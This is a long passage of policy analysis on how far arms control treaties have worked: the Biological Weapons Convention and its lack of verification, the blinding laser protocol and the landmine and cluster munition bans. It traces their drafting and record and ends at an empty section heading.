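Under Article I, each party undertakes "never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" two kinds of things. The first is germs and toxins of types or in quantities that it cannot justify by "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The second is weapons, equipment and delivery systems "designed to use" them "for hostile purposes" or in war. Only the first clause has an exception for peaceful purposes, and neither mentions research.

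Britain wanted the treaty to cover research. In *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg traces the word "research" through the drafts. The British text of 10 July 1969 would have barred parties from conducting, assisting or permitting "research aimed at production" of the forbidden agents or weapons. An earlier British working paper went further, proposing that civilian health authorities have access to any research that might arouse suspicion and that such research be open to international investigation on request.

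The British plan got a cold reception at first, partly because it dealt with biological weapons separately from gas. Rissanen recounts in *The Biological Weapons Convention* that attitudes changed after President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969. The Soviet Union dropped its objection to a separate treaty in March 1971, and that August the two superpowers submitted a joint draft that left out the word "research".

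One likely reason is that Nixon had already decided to let his own country continue research. National Security Decision Memorandum 35 (NSDM 35), issued the day he renounced the weapons, confined the American programme to research and development "for defensive purposes". This did not rule out research into the "offensive aspects" of germs where that was necessary to work out what defences were required. According to the study behind the decision, even a purely defensive programme would need some offensive work. It would concentrate on basic research, warning devices and medical treatment, whereas an offensive programme would concentrate on mass production and turning agents into weapons.

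A government that had just reserved the right to study offence had little reason to accept a ban on research "aimed at production", since its rivals could have used the phrase against it. The British wording would still have required judging purpose, because "aimed at" is also about purpose. Losing the access that Britain had proposed in its working paper probably mattered more than losing this wording.

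### Why intent became the dividing line

Leitenberg first tried to separate offensive from defensive research in 1970, at a peace research institute in Stockholm. He concluded that this was perhaps possible, but that the answer depended largely on what one already knew or suspected about the country's whole programme. He called this the programme's "intent", and later admitted that the reasoning was circular. An analyst who thinks a country wants germ weapons will read its vaccine work as preparation for them, and then treat that work as evidence that the country wants them.

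The difficulty grows with each step towards a weapon. Suppose an intelligence agency learns that a rival country is growing a dangerous germ. The rival may be making a vaccine. If it also studies how the germ spreads through air, it can say that it is designing detectors. Even building a single munition may not prove that the programme is offensive, since the United States has held that it may build one to test its own defences. Small batches of agent can serve the same purpose. Leitenberg asks at which of these steps the United States would call another country's programme offensive, and finds that it has never answered. If every step has a defensive explanation, only production in quantity and finished weapons remain as firm evidence of an offensive programme. A broad reading of "defence" can therefore reduce a ban on possession to little more than a ban on stockpiles.

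The treaty's wording also gives a state room to defend an acquisition. *A Dangerous Loophole* (Raxter, 2021) points out that Article I forbids only what has "no justification", so on an ordinary reading the state can cite any peaceful reason, however minor.

Outsiders have got this wrong in both directions. In May 2002 John Bolton, an American under secretary of state, said that Cuba had "at least a limited offensive biological warfare research and development effort". He offered no evidence. Colin Powell, his superior, then explained that Cuba had the capacity to conduct such research, which was also true of most countries in Europe. Fidel Castro replied that Cuba's institutes were open to visitors. A private American group visited nine sites in three days, but these included only five of the eleven institutes that Cuba had listed as relevant. Two years later Bolton conceded that the intelligence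 was "problematic", though he still called Cuba a threat.

A German campaign group made a similar mistake in 2001, when it accused the German army's medical laboratories of making a germ resistant to antibiotics. The laboratories did have a resistant strain, but it had come from a Swedish defence laboratory with the resistance genes already in it. The group also misunderstood why the genes were there. Researchers routinely use such genes to keep track of their experiments, and the drugs involved were not the preferred treatments for the disease.

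### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union, one of three governments entrusted with the convention's official texts, ran the largest germ weapons programme in history. In the early 1970s, around the time it signed, it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that outwardly made drugs and vaccines. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head before he left for the United States in 1992, estimated that the whole programme had more than 60,000 people at its peak, about half of them in Biopreparat and most of the rest in military and other state institutes. Some of the programme's factories were ready to switch to making weapons in a war, so the Soviet Union had a short reconstitution time without keeping every weapon in storage.

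In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and drifted over a residential district. Estimates of the deaths range from at least 66 to about a hundred. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, an explanation some Western scientists found plausible. The United States voiced its suspicions in 1980, and accusations of cheating dominated the convention's 1986 review conference, but there was no inspectorate to investigate.

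Defectors and a change of government settled the question. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, fled to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In January 1991 a British and American team visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts were evasive, and the visitors left more convinced than before. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the programme had run from the convention's early days until that year. American and Russian scientists later mapped where the Sverdlovsk victims had been on a single day in April 1979, and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military site.

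Alibek has said that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too. The Americans had no programme on that scale, but the Soviet scientists had no good way of finding out. Western governments can't be certain about Russia today either, because its three main military laboratories never opened to foreign visitors.

Two other governments broke or undermined the ban. South Africa, a party since 1975, ran a small secret programme in the 1980s. Iraq produced biological weapons before the 1991 Gulf War, when it had signed the convention but not yet ratified it.

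By the test used for chemical weapons, the convention has a mixed record. No state party is known to have fought with germ weapons since 1975. (The United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Asia, but many scientists now think the samples were bee droppings.) The absence of use is weak evidence that the convention worked, because armies rarely used germs before it either. The main exception was Japan's attacks in China. Few states violated the ban on possession, but one was a superpower that did so for seventeen years. The United States gave up its own weapons before there was a treaty. A possession ban without inspection seems to have mostly restrained governments that were already willing to comply.

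### The American projects of 2001

Lawful defensive research caused a different problem. *Defending Against Biodefence* (Rosenberg, 2003) examines three secret American projects that the *New York Times* revealed on 4 September 2001. The Pentagon's threat reduction agency had built a small germ plant from equipment anyone could buy and used it to make a harmless stand-in for anthrax. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had reportedly made resistant to vaccine. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet, a small bomb meant to spread germs.

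The germ plant is the easiest to defend because it never made a forbidden agent. The anthrax plan can also reasonably be defended, since a small amount of a new strain can show whether a vaccine still works, and Article I allows agents for protective purposes.

The bomblet is harder to justify, because the clause on weapons and delivery has no protective exception. The CIA's lawyers still decided that the project was legal, and officials said that bomblets without fuses were not functioning weapons. The lawyers could point to the words "for hostile purposes", since the United States had no hostile purpose. Rosenberg, a biologist who led a scientists' working group on biological weapons, answers that "designed to use" describes the device, whatever its makers intend. Her reading is better, because the drafters put the protective exception in the other clause and could have repeated it in this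 one. The United States would also probably not have accepted the CIA's explanation if Cuba had built the same bomblet.

Secrecy made all three projects look worse. Since 1986 the parties had promised to exchange information every year on high-risk laboratories and unusual outbreaks, to reduce suspicion. The United States left all of this work out of its returns. Rosenberg proposed that governments declare the type and location of their defensive projects and keep only sensitive results confidential. She also wanted them to stop creating new germs to assess possible threats, because an attacker has too many options for guessing to help much. But a defence department can reasonably worry that a published list of tests would show an enemy which threats the department had not prepared for.

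Defensive research also carries the risk that an individual scientist will misuse it. In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted anthrax to American politicians and news offices, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. He died before any trial, and a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax had come from. If the FBI was right, a lawful programme had supplied both the anthrax and the skill.

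### The attempt to add inspections

In 1991, the parties began looking for ways to check compliance. A group of government experts identified 21 possible measures, from reading scientific journals to inspecting sites. In 1994, the parties opened talks on a binding protocol. More than a dozen countries, including Brazil, Britain and Iran, held trial inspections at their own laboratories or factories.

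In July 2001 the United States alone rejected the chairman's draft and any further negotiation. It argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would expose defence and commercial secrets. Two weeks earlier its chief negotiator, Donald Mahley, had told a congressional subcommittee that several agencies were doing biological work that raised "ambiguities" about its purpose, and that to protect this work they had refused many of the proposed monitoring measures. The freedom to do defensive research thus helped to prevent inspection of other countries' research. The *New York Times* published its report on the secret projects six weeks after the rejection.

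It is hard to say how much the protocol would have achieved. Chemical weapons inspectors can look for tonnes of sarin, which has no peaceful use in bulk. Biological weapons are harder to find, because a state can destroy its stock and grow another from a small sample, using equipment that looks much like a vaccine maker's. The 1991 visits to Biopreparat suggest that inspectors can learn a good deal from how people behave and from buildings that don't suit their stated use. But those visitors had Pasechnik's account to guide them, and routine inspectors would usually have nothing like it.

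### Complaints without a referee

The convention has no inspectors, so a state that suspects another can ask for a consultative meeting under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. Cuba used Article V in 1997, when it alleged that an American aircraft had dropped crop pests on the island. Of the twelve states that submitted assessments, nine found that the information did not support Cuba's allegation, and China and Vietnam said that no definite conclusion was possible.

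In 2022, after invading Ukraine, Russia went further and accused Ukraine and the United States of running a weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories that had received American funding. Arms Control Law's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (2022) describes the dispute. A consultative meeting in September ended without consensus, though a large majority of the participating states rejected the charges. In October Russia made the first complaint under the convention's Article VI, submitting 309 pages of documents and a proposed resolution to create a commission of inquiry. The commission's members would have been the states then on the Security Council, which included Russia and the United States but not Ukraine.

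On 2 November only China and Russia voted for the resolution. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The UN's disarmament office had repeatedly said it knew of no such weapons programme, but it had no power to check. Several of the abstaining states objected that Russia had recycled evidence the parties had already found unconvincing. Some also worried about setting a precedent, because nobody had ever agreed on how an Article VI investigation should work.

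The charges had little support, but the procedure could not have settled even a well-founded complaint. Article V meetings decide by consensus, so the accused state can block a finding against itself. Permanent members of the Security Council can veto substantive action against themselves or their allies. Russia could also easily present ordinary public health research as sinister, because there was no inspectorate whose findings might contradict the claim.

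### Grading laboratories by risk

To avoid having to prove intent, *The INTENT Framework* (Bijl, Cürük and Ding, 2025) proposes that assessors grade laboratories on what they can observe. The name stands for indicators of technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency. Under technical risk, for example, an assessor would check whether a laboratory holds dangerous germs without good reason or lacks suitable containment. Under negligence, the assessor would look for missing safety plans and unvetted staff.

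Each indicator gets a score from 1 to 4, and the average puts the site in one of four tiers. A Tier 1 site is open and well run, while a Tier 2 site is probably peaceful but careless in places. A Tier 3 site has clear breaches or unexplained work. A Tier 4 site shows strong circumstantial evidence of deliberate misuse or dangerous negligence, which could justify a formal investigation. Bijl and colleagues expect governments to tolerate a poor grade more easily than an accusation of making weapons. Their scheme also covers carelessness, which can kill people without hostile intent.

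Averaging the scores weakens the scheme. A laboratory that scored 4 for technical risk and 1 on everything else would average 1.75, close to the "probably peaceful" tier, and a state hiding a weapons programme would have good reason to keep its paperwork perfect. Honest defence laboratories with classified projects would score badly on transparency. Bijl and colleagues acknowledge that the convention has no trained auditors, that states may fear espionage, and that poorer countries would need help to meet the standards. The scheme would probably do more to improve safety in ordinary laboratories than to expose a secret weapons programme like Biopreparat.

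### The talks in late 2026

In 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention, and verification returned to the agenda after two decades. The group failed to adopt its final report in December 2025, so the talks continued into 2026. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed or provisionally agreed 93.5 per cent of the report's text by the end of the August session.

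A deal on inspections is further off than that figure suggests. The nearly finished passages on verification set out what future discussions might cover. The two bodies the group hopes to create would review scientific developments and promote cooperation, and neither would carry out inspections. Delegates were still arguing about transfer controls. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that some states want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others insist on their right to refuse exports that could help a weapons programme.

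The last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. In a video message, UN secretary-general António Guterres reminded delegates that the convention still has no way to verify compliance (*UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, The Brussels Times, 2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The next review conference is due in 2027.

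### When research itself is the hazard

The convention leaves research alone on the assumption that the harm comes later, when somebody builds and uses a weapon. But an accident can kill people without anyone using a weapon. The release at Sverdlovsk was accidental, and the deaths stopped because anthrax hardly ever passes from person to person. An escaped germ that spreads easily could kill people on other continents, however good the purpose of the experiment. An influenza strain that reappeared in 1977 was so close to one from around 1950 that many virologists think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Some people have a similar worry about testing frontier AI models.

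Most of the argument has been about gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a germ new abilities, such as spreading more easily, to learn how it might evolve or to design vaccines. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated that a year of such work on dangerous influenza in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Because a pandemic could kill millions, even the lower figure implied about 2,000 expected deaths for each laboratory-year. Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who does such research, calculated that his own laboratory would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. The two sides made very different assumptions about how often staff become infected and whether an infection would spread, and there have been too few accidents to show which assumptions are right.

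In May 2025 President Trump ordered American agencies to stop funding "dangerous" gain-of-function research, and a detailed policy followed in July 2026. The policy states that some research should not go ahead "domestically or abroad in any circumstance" (United States Government, 2026). Older American rules relied on a limited list of germs. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that the new policy is based instead on the possible consequences of the work. It names seven kinds of research, including work that makes a germ spread more easily or evade immunity, and attempts to bring back extinct germs. Offenders can lose their federal funding and be ineligible for new life sciences grants for up to five years.

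In the *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, the agency's director called this the first explicit prohibition. It bans only federal funding. It does not cover privately funded work, though a government group is to consider further rules, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

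Many scientists object, including some who want stricter control. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) argues that the categories are too broad and will weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer would rather spend money on safer buildings and better training. Lipsitch himself thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict, depending on how officials apply it, according to the Chinese outlet Huxiu (2026). Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, sees the policy as an attempt to scare people away from all infectious disease research. All 40 projects that officials had suspended in 2025 remained on hold under the new policy. About half of them were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

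The tuberculosis cases are a strong objection to how officials have applied the rule, but they do not show that every such experiment is worth its risk. Under the new test, officials no longer have to judge what a scientist intends, but somebody has to predict what an experiment will produce. That is difficult because scientists do experiments largely to find out what will happen.

Mirror life is an easier case. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves, and a mirror organism would be made of the opposite versions. Nobody has made one. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade immune systems and have few natural enemies, and so could spread largely unchecked through people, animals and plants. They asked researchers not to create such bacteria unless strong evidence showed that it was safe. Some of them, including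 Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards mirror cells and stopped.

The American policy of July 2026 also bars federal money for mirror life, but no government has yet passed a law against it. Huxiu reports that scientists disagree about a ban. The sceptics say that mirror bacteria are many years away and may not thrive because they would find little suitable food. They also worry that a broad rule would restrict work on mirror molecules, which may be useful as long-lasting drugs. The 38 signatories had tried to address this concern by leaving such molecules out of their request.

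Giving up mirror bacteria would sacrifice very little at present, since no army has asked for them and no treatment depends on them. Gain-of-function research already supports laboratories and careers and has some medical uses, so limiting it requires officials who can tell a dangerous influenza experiment from an ordinary tuberculosis one. The 40 suspended projects suggest that officials cannot yet do this reliably.

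## Has the ban on blinding lasers held although research and production stay legal?

The blinding laser protocol bans only the weapon's use and transfer, so it demands much less of its parties than the biological convention does. No state party is confirmed to have done either since the protocol took effect on 30 July 1998. But armies have fielded several kinds of laser that can damage eyes, and it is unclear how many armies ever wanted to blind anyone permanently.

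### The four articles

A fairly weak laser can blind because the eye's lens focuses the beam to a point on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This makes the beam about 100,000 times more intense, according to *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), a report by the campaign group Human Rights Watch. Binoculars gather still more light. Many military lasers also work in the near infrared, which people can't see, so victims have no reason to blink. Doctors cannot repair a burned retina.

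Article 1 of the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) bans lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently. It protects "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses. Article 2 requires "all feasible precautions", including training, to avoid permanently blinding people with other lasers. Article 3 exempts blinding that is a side effect of legitimate military use, including use against optical equipment. Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible loss that leaves a person unable to see at 20 feet what a person with normal vision sees at 200.

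The delegates disagreed about the word "specifically". The French took it to mean "exclusively", and the British preferred "primarily". The Americans said it also covered a laser for which blinding was just one of several functions. Doswald-Beck reports that the Red Cross delegate urged the conference to write the American meaning into the text, and it did. Otherwise a manufacturer could have made a blinding laser legal by adding a second function.

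The exception for optical equipment leaves a larger gap. A laser aimed at a television camera can burn out the sensor without hitting anyone's eye, but one aimed at ordinary binoculars passes through the glass into the soldier's eye. Doswald-Beck argues that such blinding is deliberate, so Article 3 cannot excuse it. Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, concluded that the letter of the law protects only the naked eye. The words "unenhanced vision" favour Arkin's reading. But a laser that blinds someone through binoculars at long range will usually blind the naked eye at closer range, and its maker would have to argue that it was not designed to do so.

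Even the eyesight figure in Article 4 is poorly suited to laser injuries. An eye specialist told delegates that the scale measures blur, as in cataracts, whereas lasers destroy patches of the retina. The delegates kept the number because they wanted a fixed test for violations, and one delegation added that its weapons designers needed a fixed number too.

The protocol also has no procedure for complaints. Austria proposed that parties at least consult one another about compliance problems, and India strongly supported this, but the conference ran out of time.

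### How the ban came about

Sweden first raised the subject of blinding lasers in the 1970s, without success. It tried again with Switzerland at an international Red Cross conference in 1986, but most governments there thought these weapons were science fiction. Staff at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) then began following the military press and found that several armies were developing such weapons.

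The ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. At the first, the experts considered whether anyone was likely to make blinding lasers in quantity and whether the weapons would work. At the second, they studied the technology and its effects on the eye. At the third, surgeons and psychiatrists compared blindness with other war wounds, because opponents of a ban kept saying that it was better to be blinded than killed. The main reply, given in *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters 1996), is that ordinary weapons kill only about a quarter of the people they hit, and about half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days, but a blinded soldier never returns. At the last meeting, 37 officials from 22 countries disagreed about whether blinding was already illegal, though most participants wanted a new treaty rule.

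In 1993 France asked for a review of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, mainly to tighten its rules on landmines. Sweden successfully pressed for the review to allow new additions too, which created an opportunity for a protocol on blinding lasers. By January 1995, 25 countries supported one, and only the United States opposed having one at all. Its army lawyers had decided in 1988 that blinding an enemy soldier with a laser was lawful.

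Two weapons then made the subject urgent. That spring the Chinese company Norinco exhibited the ZM-87, a 33-kilogram laser on a tripod, at an arms fair in the Philippines. Norinco's sales leaflet advertised the laser's ability to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers, and its specifications listed a range of two to three kilometres for injuring the naked eye. The US Army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), which clipped onto a rifle and could burn a retina from about 900 metres.

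In May, Human Rights Watch (1995) named ten American laser weapon programmes, including LCMS, Stingray, Dazer and Coronet Prince. The military described them all as tools for disrupting optical devices, from binoculars to infrared sensors, but all appeared able to blind people too. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, asking for a ban on deliberate blinding.

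The American position then changed quickly. On 31 August the army signed a $16.8 million contract for 25 training sets and 50 LCMS weapons, the first of about 2,500 it planned to buy. The next day Perry prohibited lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently and announced support for an international ban. His wording became the core of Article 1. On 5 October, while delegates in Vienna were settling the text, Perry's deputy ordered the army to end the LCMS programme. The conference adopted the protocol on 13 October, though its talks on landmines had deadlocked.

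### What became of the weapons

An American army lawyer soon tried to narrow the ban, claiming in a memorandum of November 1995 that the conference had meant to prohibit only mass blinding, so soldiers could still lawfully blind individual enemies. Two members of Congress objected, and Perry rejected the interpretation in May 1996. Peters, who had attended the conference for Human Rights Watch, quotes Perry's reply. Perry accepted that research, development and production remained legal, but said the Pentagon had "no intent to spend money developing weapons we are prohibited from using".

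The technology survived in other forms. *Optical warfare* (Haystead, 1997) describes how the army kept some of the LCMS money and turned the weapon into a detector, which swept an area with a weak infrared laser to detect reflections from enemy lenses. Its beam was hazardous to eyes only within 25 metres. Stingray, built for armoured vehicles, also went to training units as a detector, with its offensive mode unused. Coronet Prince, an aircraft pod meant to disable air-defence sights, had finished its flight tests in 1989 and ended up in a museum, but the air force passed its results to classified programmes.

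Human Rights Watch (1998) acknowledged that the Pentagon had cancelled several blinding lasers, but feared that others were returning as dazzlers, lasers meant to blind only temporarily. One was the Saber 203, which American marines had taken to Somalia in early 1995. Their commander had forbidden them to dazzle anyone with it, and they scared people off by putting its spot of light on their chests.

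China's record is less clear. Doswald-Beck saw signs in 1996 that Norinco had withdrawn the ZM-87 from sale, and Mines Action Canada's *Lessons from Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons for the Current Discussions* (2014) credits the protocol with halting both American and Chinese development. But the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative American news site, later found a photo report in China's official military newspaper about the army's updated "blinding laser weapons", which the newspaper said could blind targets at short range or damage night-vision equipment. The Free Beacon called this an apparent violation. If the weapons were designed to blind people, using them in war would be illegal, but stockpiling them or issuing them to troops would not.

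### Dazzlers, range-finders and drone-killers

Dazzlers are the lawful devices most similar to the banned weapon. British troops in Afghanistan used one with a range of 300 metres to warn people who came too near, and American troops used a similar device there and in Iraq. The devices gave soldiers at checkpoints something to try before shooting, and probably saved some drivers' lives.

A laser strong enough to dazzle at one distance will injure at a shorter one. Drollette (2014), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that a beam bright enough to dazzle at 300 metres can do permanent damage at 50. Some makers have built in safeguards, such as an American model that measures the distance to the target and shuts off if anybody is closer than 41 metres. Haystead quotes the eye specialist Myron Wolbarsht, who thought in the 1990s that dazzling someone in daylight would almost inevitably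 blind them. Later devices suggest he was too pessimistic, but their safety depends on the sensor working or the soldier staying calm.

Drollette also interviewed scientists working for the air force in 2000, who were studying which laser settings do the most harm to the eye in order to protect American troops. They conceded that their work could easily be used to blind an enemy. Defensive research on germs has the same problem, but turning laser research into a weapon takes even less further work.

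Range-finders, which bounce a laser off a target to measure its distance, were in wide military use long before the protocol, and delegates took care to keep them legal. Haystead gives a hazard distance of about six kilometres for one common tank range-finder, and about 26 kilometres for anyone looking back through eight-power binoculars. These are distances at which the beam may be unsafe, so it would blind someone only at shorter range. But the US Marine Corps warned in the 1990s that modifying such lasers was cheap and relatively simple, and made any of them a potential weapon. A modern army could therefore probably produce a crude blinding laser quickly.

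High-energy lasers destroy machines by heating them. In February 2026 the American military used one near Fort Hancock, Texas, to bring down a drone that turned out to belong to the US border agency (Funk and Toropin, 2026, *US military uses laser to take down CBP drone, lawmakers say*). Article 1 does not cover a laser designed to burn drones, although in war Article 2 would still require care to avoid blinding people. *China's LY-1 Laser Weapon under Protocol IV* (Hera, Daniel and Miftahur, 2026) discusses China's own system, the LY-1, as a dual-use weapon, and contrasts China, which the protocol binds, with Indonesia, which has not joined.

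The protocol permits lasers meant to kill soldiers but not lasers meant to blind them permanently. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, Crootof (2015) calls this distinction "morally bizarre" but explainable.

### Injuries and incidents

Military lasers had injured people before the ban. In the 1991 Gulf War, an American soldier was looking through a range-finder at an Iraqi bunker when he saw a red flash and lost sight in his left eye. Another was hurt during an exercise among friendly forces. A 19-year-old German civilian suffered bleeding in both retinas after watching an American tank on manoeuvres from 25 metres away.

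Deliberate use is harder to establish. Human Rights Watch quoted American military intelligence analysts who thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s. A 1997 CIA document, whose origin is hard to trace, reports more than 4,000 Iranian eye casualties from Iraqi lasers and concludes that Iraq used some of the lasers to injure. If that is true, the weapon had already been used in war on a considerable scale, and the ban was less preemptive than its supporters believe.

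Ships' crews have pointed lasers at aircraft for decades. American authorities reported four incidents involving Soviet ships in October and November 1989, one of which caused a "visual injury". The two countries had signed an agreement that June to prevent dangerous uses of lasers, but it did not take effect until January 1990.

Such incidents continue. In July 2025 Germany summoned the Chinese ambassador after a Chinese warship aimed a laser at a German surveillance aircraft over the Red Sea (Euronews, 2025). Naharnet's *Berlin says China targeted German plane with laser over Red Sea* lists earlier complaints against China by Australia in 2022 and the Philippines in 2023. In November 2025 the crew of the Russian ship *Yantar* aimed lasers at the pilots of a British patrol aircraft (Royal Navy, 2025). Britain's defence minister responded that "military options" were ready if the ship became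 a threat, according to Reuters' *UK Says ‘Military Options Ready’ as Russian ship Uses Lasers* (2025).

These acts were reckless, but they are poor evidence that the ban is failing. Germany complained that the ship had endangered its personnel, and Australia complained of "an act of intimidation", but neither complaint alleged that anyone had gone blind. To show a violation, a government would have to prove that the laser was designed to blind permanently, and it seldom gets to examine the device. The countries involved were also not at war with each other. Austria had wanted the protocol to apply in peacetime too, but the final text does not say that it does.

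### An early ban or an unwanted weapon?

One explanation for the lack of violations is that governments acted before armies came to depend on the weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* makes this case and offers the protocol as a model for the talks on autonomous weapons under the same parent convention. In 1995 no army had large numbers of blinding lasers, or many officers whose careers depended on them, so governments lost little by giving them up. Proliferation was another argument for a ban, because the experts who met in 1991 expected rich countries to have these weapons to themselves for at most 20 or 30 years before their own soldiers faced them.

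*Precedent for Preemption* goes too far when it says that blinding lasers have never been produced, since Norinco had one on sale. Banning a weapon before it is used in battle also doesn't guarantee that the ban will hold. Doswald-Beck describes the protocol as the first such ban since 1868, when states outlawed small exploding bullets, but this overlooks the 1899 Hague declaration on gas shells, which also came before the weapon's use and broke down in the First World War.

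Crootof instead attributes the record to how little states gave up, since blinding lasers were not uniquely effective and dazzlers could often do the same job. The American experience largely supports this. By one estimate, the United States had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons over some twenty years without fully fielding any. It sent two Stingrays to the Gulf War but never used them. A laser needs a clear line of sight, smoke and dust weaken it, and the gunner cannot easily tell whether the beam has hit. The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out* reports that when the Pentagon cancelled LCMS, its spokesman called the weapon of little real value and said that a soldier carrying its heavy backpack could have carried nothing else.

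Officials have a reason to belittle a weapon they have just given up under pressure. Some officers plainly wanted such a laser. The army had signed the contract only weeks before, and the Marine Corps ranked a similar laser fourteenth among the 29 kinds of equipment it most needed for close combat.

In 1994 army lawyers concluded that LCMS would remain legal even under a ban on lasers designed solely to blind, because its main purpose was to disrupt optics. Human Rights Watch suspected that Perry had chosen his words to protect it. The United States cancelled it anyway, which suggests that public pressure and the wish to lead the negotiations had some effect beyond the ban's wording. The cancellation is the best evidence that the campaign for a ban restrained anybody, although it concerns one weapon of modest value.

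The protocol defines banned lasers by what they are designed to do, so applying it relies heavily on what the maker says the device is for, and the protocol provides nobody to check. Quantity is weaker evidence of purpose for lasers than for germs or nerve agents, since a thousand lasers could as easily be for dazzling as for blinding. A technical limit, such as a maximum power at a given distance, would have been easier to check on a test bench. The ICRC opposed attempting one because it would have been very difficult to draft and would have delayed the protocol. It would probably also have needed regular revision as lasers changed.

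Low military value seems to explain most of the restraint. The ban's early date also helped, because it made it easier to cancel a weapon that few people valued.

Better evidence could change that judgement. Procurement records from the 1990s, especially Chinese ones, might show whether officials dropped these weapons on legal advice or because they performed badly. Restraint by states outside the protocol is weaker evidence, because it could come from the stigma or from lack of interest. *Blinding Laser Weapons (Rule 86)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) also treats the ban on use as customary law, which would bind those states too. The evidence would be stronger if states outside the protocol began using blinding lasers effectively while parties to the protocol with the same technology held back.

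A war could provide a harder test of the ban. Suppose a party to the protocol were losing many infantry to snipers and missile crews who aimed through direct optics, and it had blinding lasers that would stop them where dazzlers had failed. If its commanders left those lasers in store, the ban would deserve much of the credit. The most useful evidence about dazzlers would come from eye clinics. If people whom soldiers had dazzled at checkpoints often had permanent retinal burns, the protocol, by banning only lasers designed to blind, would be allowing much of the harm it was meant to prevent.

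## What do the landmine and cluster munition bans show about how fast a banned weapon can return?

Few armies wanted blinding lasers, but anti-personnel landmines were ordinary equipment when most of the world banned them in 1997. Several governments have now decided that they need them again. Finland destroyed more than a million mines to comply with the ban, left the treaty in January 2026, and plans to buy a million new ones. Because it has announced each step publicly, its case is an unusually good measure of how long a country takes to rebuild a stockpile after a ban on possession.

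### What the two conventions forbid

The Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel landmines, took effect in March 1999. Canada and its partners negotiated it outside the UN's disarmament talks, which require consensus. Its parties promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, hold or transfer the mines. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), they must also destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten, and they may not attach reservations. No party could therefore keep a right to retaliate in kind, as many states had done through reservations to the Geneva Protocol.

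The treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to explode when a person is present, comes close or touches it. Mines designed for vehicles stay legal, even if they carry a device that sets them off when somebody tampers with them. The Claymore, a charge that throws fragments in one direction, is also legal if a soldier fires it on command, but it is banned if it is set up with a tripwire.

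The cluster munitions convention of 2008 follows most of this structure. A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters small explosive charges, called submunitions, over a wide area. Many fail to explode on landing and can still explode later if disturbed, much as mines do. Parties have eight years to destroy their stocks. The ban exempts some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, if each submunition can find a single target and destroy itself when it fails to find one.

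Both conventions let parties keep some live weapons to develop methods of finding, clearing and destroying them, and to train people in those methods. The number may not exceed the minimum "absolutely necessary", but neither text gives a figure, whereas the chemical convention sets a limit of one tonne. Parties now keep very few cluster munitions under this exemption. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the campaigners' yearly Cluster Munition Monitor, counts six parties that still hold live munitions for research and training. Germany has the most, with 50 munitions and 3,150 submunitions. Some parties to the mine ban have kept more than ten thousand mines each. That is still only about one per cent of Finland's former stock and would be of little use in a war, although soldiers who train on live mines learn how they work.

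Neither convention tried to remove the engineering knowledge. In June 2025 the Finnish Parliament's Defence Committee reported, in *Valiokunnan lausunto PuVL 4/2025 vp* (2025), what it had heard from officers and manufacturers about making mines again. They said the basic technology is simple, and the explosive charge hardly differs from other charges and needs the same raw materials. The fuze is the hardest part, but Finnish companies know how to make both mechanical and sensor fuzes. Finland had also been expanding its explosives production since 2022, which the mine ban did not prevent. A country that makes shells and anti-tank mines has most of what it needs to make anti-personnel mines.

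### What the bans achieved

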